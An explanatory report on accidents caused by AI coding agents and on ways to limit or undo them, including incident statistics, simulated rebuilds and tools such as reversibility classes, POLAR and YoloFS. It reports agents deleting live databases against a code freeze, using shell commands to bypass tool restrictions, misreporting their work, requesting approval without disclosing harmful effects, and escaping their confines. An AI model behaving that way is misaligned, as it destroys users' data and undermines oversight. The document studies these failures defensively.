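The figures of 0.07% and nearly 60% describe the same technology but measure different things. Tang and colleagues calculated severe cases as a share of all the disagreements they could find in ordinary sessions, most of which were trivial. Al Hasan and Biswas calculated them as a share of failures that had annoyed someone enough to write a public complaint and that reviewers had then confirmed as safety problems.

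Suppose developers run 100,000 sessions, in which agents make 1,000 minor mistakes and 10 serious ones. If people report half of the serious mistakes but only 1% of the minor ones, the public record will contain five serious mistakes and ten minor ones. Serious mistakes then make up a third of the reports, but only about 1% of all mistakes, and they occur in 0.01% of sessions. Only the last figure approximates the risk of a serious mistake in a developer's next session.

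The studies also define severity differently. In the study of complaints, a severe failure that took a week of hard work to repair could count as "high". Tang and colleagues reserved their worst class for damage that was hard to reverse, and a language model judged this from the conversation alone.

Session records have the opposite bias, because they miss damage that appears later. The developer with the $2,400 bill would have had no reason to object during the session, so Tang and colleagues' method would not have counted the mistake. The corrupted file in Yan's example reached the project's history and backups, and its owner didn't notice for days. Among the file reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when, if ever, the user found out, the user found out only later in 10%, and the victim never noticed in another 8%. Developers may also quietly fix a problem without telling the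 agent. The people in the sample worked in public or chose to share their sessions, so they may not represent companies that run agents on private systems with live customer data.

The true rate of lasting damage could therefore be well above one in 1,870 sessions, but the collections of complaints can't show how far above, since nobody knows how many sessions produced them. Kumar and colleagues make this point about their own registry. Test designers can still use it to see which kinds of failure have occurred. It exposed a large gap in a widely used set of 1,054 security tests, which contained only attacks, although 92 of the registry's records had no attacker.

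Trends are also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues found 13 suitable incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, yet the number of disagreements per message fell over the period that Tang and colleagues studied. Both can be true if people now use agents much more, and journalists have probably also become keener to report agents' accidents. Among the disagreements Tang and colleagues studied, a growing share involved agents that broke explicit rules or misreported their own work. Better programming skill doesn't seem to reduce these faults as quickly as it reduces faulty code.

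### Testing the causes of incidents

Accident reports may also be wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76, usually for a wrong number, date or model name, and found that two conflicted with their sources. For example, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

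They then rebuilt 96 of the incidents in simulated environments, some in more than one version. For nearly every version, they also made a matched copy without the supposed cause. If agents do harm in a version but not in its copy, the supposed cause was probably real.

In one of the incidents, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was allowed to change the software. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live website shared a database. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a faulty search function. A sensible programmer would fix it and run the project's tests, but these tests recreate a table in the shared database, which deletes 1,206 live records. In the matched copy, the tests use a temporary database. Current models deleted the records in about half of the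 sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

Across all 108 versions, five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% in the matched copies. This comparison is much stronger evidence about causes than any collection of complaints. The rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately placed a hazard on the path an agent would normally take, and most real tasks contain no such hazard.

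Some old mistakes seem to be disappearing. The five models never repeated the harm in 51 of the versions, but older or weaker models repeated it in 23 of those 51 with the set-up unchanged. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 versions it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

Of the 72 incidents that harmed people in the real world, 62 had no attacker. The most common cause was that an agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live system instead of a test system. The agents were mostly doing their assigned tasks but overlooked something that a person familiar with the system would have known. Several errors that an inexperienced agent might make in theory are thus already common in practice, particularly not knowing what an action will do and treating a new situation as a familiar one.

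### The scale of the recorded harm

The agents in these studies of coding work all knew a great deal before they started. Even ROME, which was learning by trial and error when it began to mine cryptocurrency, had already learned from a vast amount of text. The studies are therefore good evidence of how trained models behave in unfamiliar settings, but they provide almost no evidence about agents that start with no knowledge, which hardly anyone uses for real work.

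None of the recorded cases is a large-scale catastrophe. The typical victim lost files, money or several days of work, and the worst cases disrupted a company and its customers. This is mildly reassuring, given how many people now use agents. But most of these agents had access only to a developer's computer or one company's accounts, which limited the damage regardless of how they behaved. These cases therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if an agent were in charge of a power grid.

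The Hugging Face attack came closest to one of the ways many small errors could add up to something larger. Hundreds of agents influenced one another, left the places they were supposed to stay in, and spent a weekend moving through another company's systems. It started with a set of tasks that nobody could complete, and no attacker had sent the agents there.

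## Tests of ways to limit or undo damage

Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed deletions on the route that the agent used. The delay protects customers even if an agent is completely wrong about what it is deleting. Engineers can get similar protection by restricting an agent's access, rehearsing an action in a sandbox or requiring a person's approval. After a mistake, they may be able to undo the damage if they saved the earlier state. Otherwise, they can try to compensate for it.

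### Restricting access and rehearsing

An agent that can't access pg_xlog can't empty it, even if it is sure the directory holds old messages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping backups out of the agent's reach, because it could still delete them despite a warning in its instructions. Jarmak also recommends expanding an agent's authority one class of action at a time, so a good record of editing files wouldn't count as evidence that the agent is ready to manage a database. The infant studies support this caution, since babies who judged gaps well while sitting often fell into them when crawling.

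Most coding agents come with some restrictions, but Zhong and colleagues found that such guardrails had failed in 147 of their 290 reports. In 77 of these, the agent used the command line to bypass a rule that covered only its built-in tools. For example, if its file-reading tool is blocked from opening a file, the agent can often print the same file with a short command. Some products therefore block commands that look dangerous, but an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the file with a line of Python, and a harmless-looking command can do damage with unusual settings.

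Sandboxes failed in 41 reports, often because they blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, yet let the agent delete anything inside them. Some products offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and users who see this offer repeatedly tend to turn the sandbox off. One user turned off delete protection, a separate safeguard, so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

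An operator can also rehearse a risky action in a sandbox, but the rehearsal has to run far enough to reveal the damage. When Zhong and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex commands with hidden harmful effects, its sandbox stopped them partway. Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox but didn't mention the harmful effects. A rehearsal of emptying pg_xlog would likewise have to include a crash to reveal the damage.

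### Five classes of reversibility

If an agent has access to something dangerous, its operator has to decide which actions it may take alone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose basing this on how well somebody could reverse each action. They define five classes and have assigned one to each of 536 tools that agents can use:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule | Tools |
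|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify somebody | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside organisation, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
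| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

1. Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever is acting can already put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion met only the first, because Crane needed Railway's help to restore the data and the loss had already affected the rental businesses. The deletion therefore belongs in R3 at best, and an agent following these rules would have had to ask before deleting the data.

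The classifier puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4. An operator can move some actions to R1 by saving a copy beforehand, but the system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. Saving a copy can't lower the class of an action that reveals information to outsiders. The classes also don't cover malfunctions, where a tool does something other than what the agent requested.

More than half of the tools in the registry that change anything (115 of 203) are in R4. The registry counts tools, not how often agents use them, so the share of agents' changes that are irreversible may be higher or lower. The ratings are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI.

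In their own check of the ratings, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 of them, and agreed with the registry on only 75. Sufi rated 67 tools higher than the registry did and six lower. The two sets of ratings agreed fairly well on R0 and R4 but hardly at all on R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi left only one of the 31 R1 tools in that class and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. If those higher ratings are right, an agent following the registry would sometimes act alone when it should have asked.

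The review can't establish which ratings are right, because Sufi helped create the system and approved most of the new ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. Some of the disagreement is about which effects count as part of an action. For example, changing a shared document may automatically email everyone who uses it, but the registry's rating of whether the change is restorable doesn't take such incidental notices into account.

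### The cost of asking for approval

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when the agent would have had to stop and ask. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. It would have stopped at least once in 651 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded. A simpler rule, asking before every change, would have produced 1,895 questions, so the five classes did not reduce the number of questions. Saving copies of files first would have removed only one question from the harmless runs.

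In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. With the more elaborate rules, their system would have paused to ask a person about all 29, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. When the researchers treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading rather than as a way to leak information, the total fell to 18, the same as under the simpler rule. The runs were already over, so nobody answered the questions, and the experiment can't show how many attacks a person would have stopped.

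People who are asked for approval too often stop reading the questions. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with users' approval contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the question gave too little information for a sensible answer. For instance, approving the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever setup.py contains. These reports are complaints and don't measure attention, but a rough calculation shows why it would lapse. Tang and colleagues found severe damage in about one session in 1,870. At 1.6 questions per session, a person would answer about 3,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. At ten seconds each, that would take more than eight hours.

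A person's refusal must also stop the action. Jarmak warns that some review systems record a rejection but still let the agent go ahead.

### Looking for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can refuse some of an agent's actions without asking anyone. Before the agent makes a change, the program looks for a way to reverse it, using a manually written list of how to undo each tool's effects. Some tools' effects can be reversed exactly, some can be reversed only under certain conditions, some can only be partly compensated for, and the rest can't be undone.

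When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks the current records, assembles a sequence of reversing steps and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the list author's confidence in that entry. Partial compensation scores

w × (1 − loss)

where the author chooses a number between 0 and 1 for the loss. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the change if this is below 0.8. Suppose an agent wants to make a booking that the customer could cancel for a fee. If w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.3, the score is 0.665, so POLAR refuses.

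The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541. Its score on the shop tasks also fell, from 0.383 to 0.173.

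One possible explanation is that weaker models propose more mistaken changes, so blocking their changes lowers their scores less. A good agent often makes an irreversible change because the customer wants it, and POLAR's score doesn't measure whether the change is right. Kang and colleagues also point out that task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR doesn't test the planned sequence of reversing steps before allowing a change.

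### A file system that holds changes back

An operating system's file system stores files and finds them by name. Zhong and colleagues built one for agents, called YoloFS, which lets an agent work freely but keeps its changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stores any changes separately but shows the agent its files as though the changes were real.
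2. YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, altered or deleted.
3. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot. It can also change its mind, because YoloFS keeps the abandoned version.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Snapshots can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user for permission when a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, and blocks access if the user doesn't answer in time. The user can make the answer permanent for that file or folder. It then applies to any command the agent uses, so the agent can't get around it by rewording the command, as it could with rules that check only the wording.

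The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an apparently ordinary command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of these, a command meant to tidy the layout of some code also deleted two documents. Claude Code saw the deletions in the list of changes, went back and found the cause.

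In the other three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes but treated them as acceptable. For example, a script copied a program's source code to a new place and then deleted the original, which Claude Code treated as a normal part of the process. The real files were safe until the user accepted the changes. These projects contained at most 41 lines of code, so a user could easily check everything, but a user facing 1,000 changed files might accept them all without checking.

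On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% against 98%) and interrupted the user less than half as often (0.4 times per task against 0.9). Codex without YoloFS interrupted the user as rarely as Claude Code did with it. A program answered all the questions, choosing "allow" whenever it could, so the test measures how often a person would have to respond but not how carefully they would read the questions.

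If the agent in the disk-space example had emptied pg_xlog under YoloFS, the live database would have kept its files, and the disk would have gained no space, until the operator accepted the deletion. pg_xlog would have appeared in the list of changes, but an operator who thought it held old messages would probably have accepted the deletion. YoloFS also covers only files. It couldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent there sent its request straight to another company.

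### When restoring a file erases someone's work

A saved copy can itself cause damage if somebody has changed the original since the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. An agent's edit came first, in some cases followed by a colleague's, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways. The results were the same for all four files:

| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
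|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved file | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if nothing else has changed | Restores the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Restores the file | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one to work out who changed what. If the two edits overlap, it leaves the decision to a person.

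A database can lose work in the same way. In another test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so comparing the two states would have suggested a perfect recovery. In a test with Git, a program that records the history of a software project, undoing the latest change removed a colleague's contribution from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

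Closing a browser tab can be reversible in one program and not in another. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a more elaborate editor. A registry that gives every "close tab" action the same reversibility class will therefore be wrong for some users.

The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. They also made the edits one after another and didn't test what happens if somebody changes a file during the recovery. Still, the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work a restoration is likely to put at risk. Operators who test their backups should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

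### Compensating for what nobody can undo

Some actions can't be exactly reversed but have a reasonable remedy, such as refunding a wrong charge. Kang and colleagues describe how agent designers have adopted the Saga pattern, a database method from 1987 that pairs each step of a long job with a compensating step. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer may still have to pay a cancellation fee.

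One system, SagaLLM, writes these compensating steps when it plans the job. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of this approach alongside POLAR. On the airline tasks, both methods raised the scores of the four weaker models, POLAR by more, and lowered the scores of the two strongest.

Restoring an agent to a saved state can cause new damage if the agent has already acted on the outside world. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then crashes. If its operator restores it to a point before the payment, it won't remember paying and may pay again. Jarmak's remedy is to record the intended payment under a unique number before sending it. The restored agent then reuses that number, and if the bank checks for repeated numbers, it can return the first result instead of paying twice.

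Money can't compensate for every harm. Once a stranger has read a customer's medical records, the company can't undo the disclosure, so only measures taken beforehand are useful in such cases.

### Releasing changes in stages

The measures described so far apply to single actions. An operator can also limit the damage from a new version of an agent by giving it to a few users first. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents and updates 100 of them for a 14-day trial. If the update contains a flaw that causes one accident in every 1,000 days of an agent's work, the company has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one accident during the trial. If it had updated all the agents at once, it could have expected ten accidents a day. But a flaw that causes accidents 100 times less often has only a 1.4% chance of causing one during the trial, and would cause one about every ten days once all the agents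 had the update.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period at a more dangerous stage, when a new model starts helping to build its successor (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). He called for legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improving AI, under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to work on the next one. He opposed a complete pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely.

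Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Its CEO, Amodei, said that it might lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the postponement was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

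Some critics think these waits are far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because developers keep working with their previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but this explanation is convincing for any company that releases models often.

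In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to somebody driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, they need to stop, and Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate and that its pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race too.

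David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A fixed wait might hurt a small company more than a rich one, which would be a reason to apply it only to the most capable models, but it could still improve safety.

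The total delay matters less for catching early mistakes than what testers can learn during it. Two weeks may be enough to find a frequent fault but not a rare one. A waiting period also ends on schedule whether or not the tests have gone well, whereas the rule that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested for self-improving programs keeps the system paused until some version passes.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

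Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because a device's software may change after they have approved it. In the United States, a maker can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the Food and Drug Administration issued in August 2025. The plan should contain three parts:

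- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it describes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan might let the maker of a program that reads X-rays retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided the new version passes a particular test. The agency reviews the test before it knows the result, which makes it harder for the maker to choose an easier one later.

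The approach has become broader. An earlier final version of the FDA guidance had already extended its title from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). But a plan doesn't authorise every change, and the August version also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

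Such a plan suits software whose makers know roughly how it will change. Writing one would be much harder for a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which generates its own new features. Its developers could agree in advance on which tests every version must pass and which parts it must never alter, but they couldn't describe the changes in advance. Even the agreed tests may become outdated, as they did for the programs that passed every check until the rules for permissions changed.
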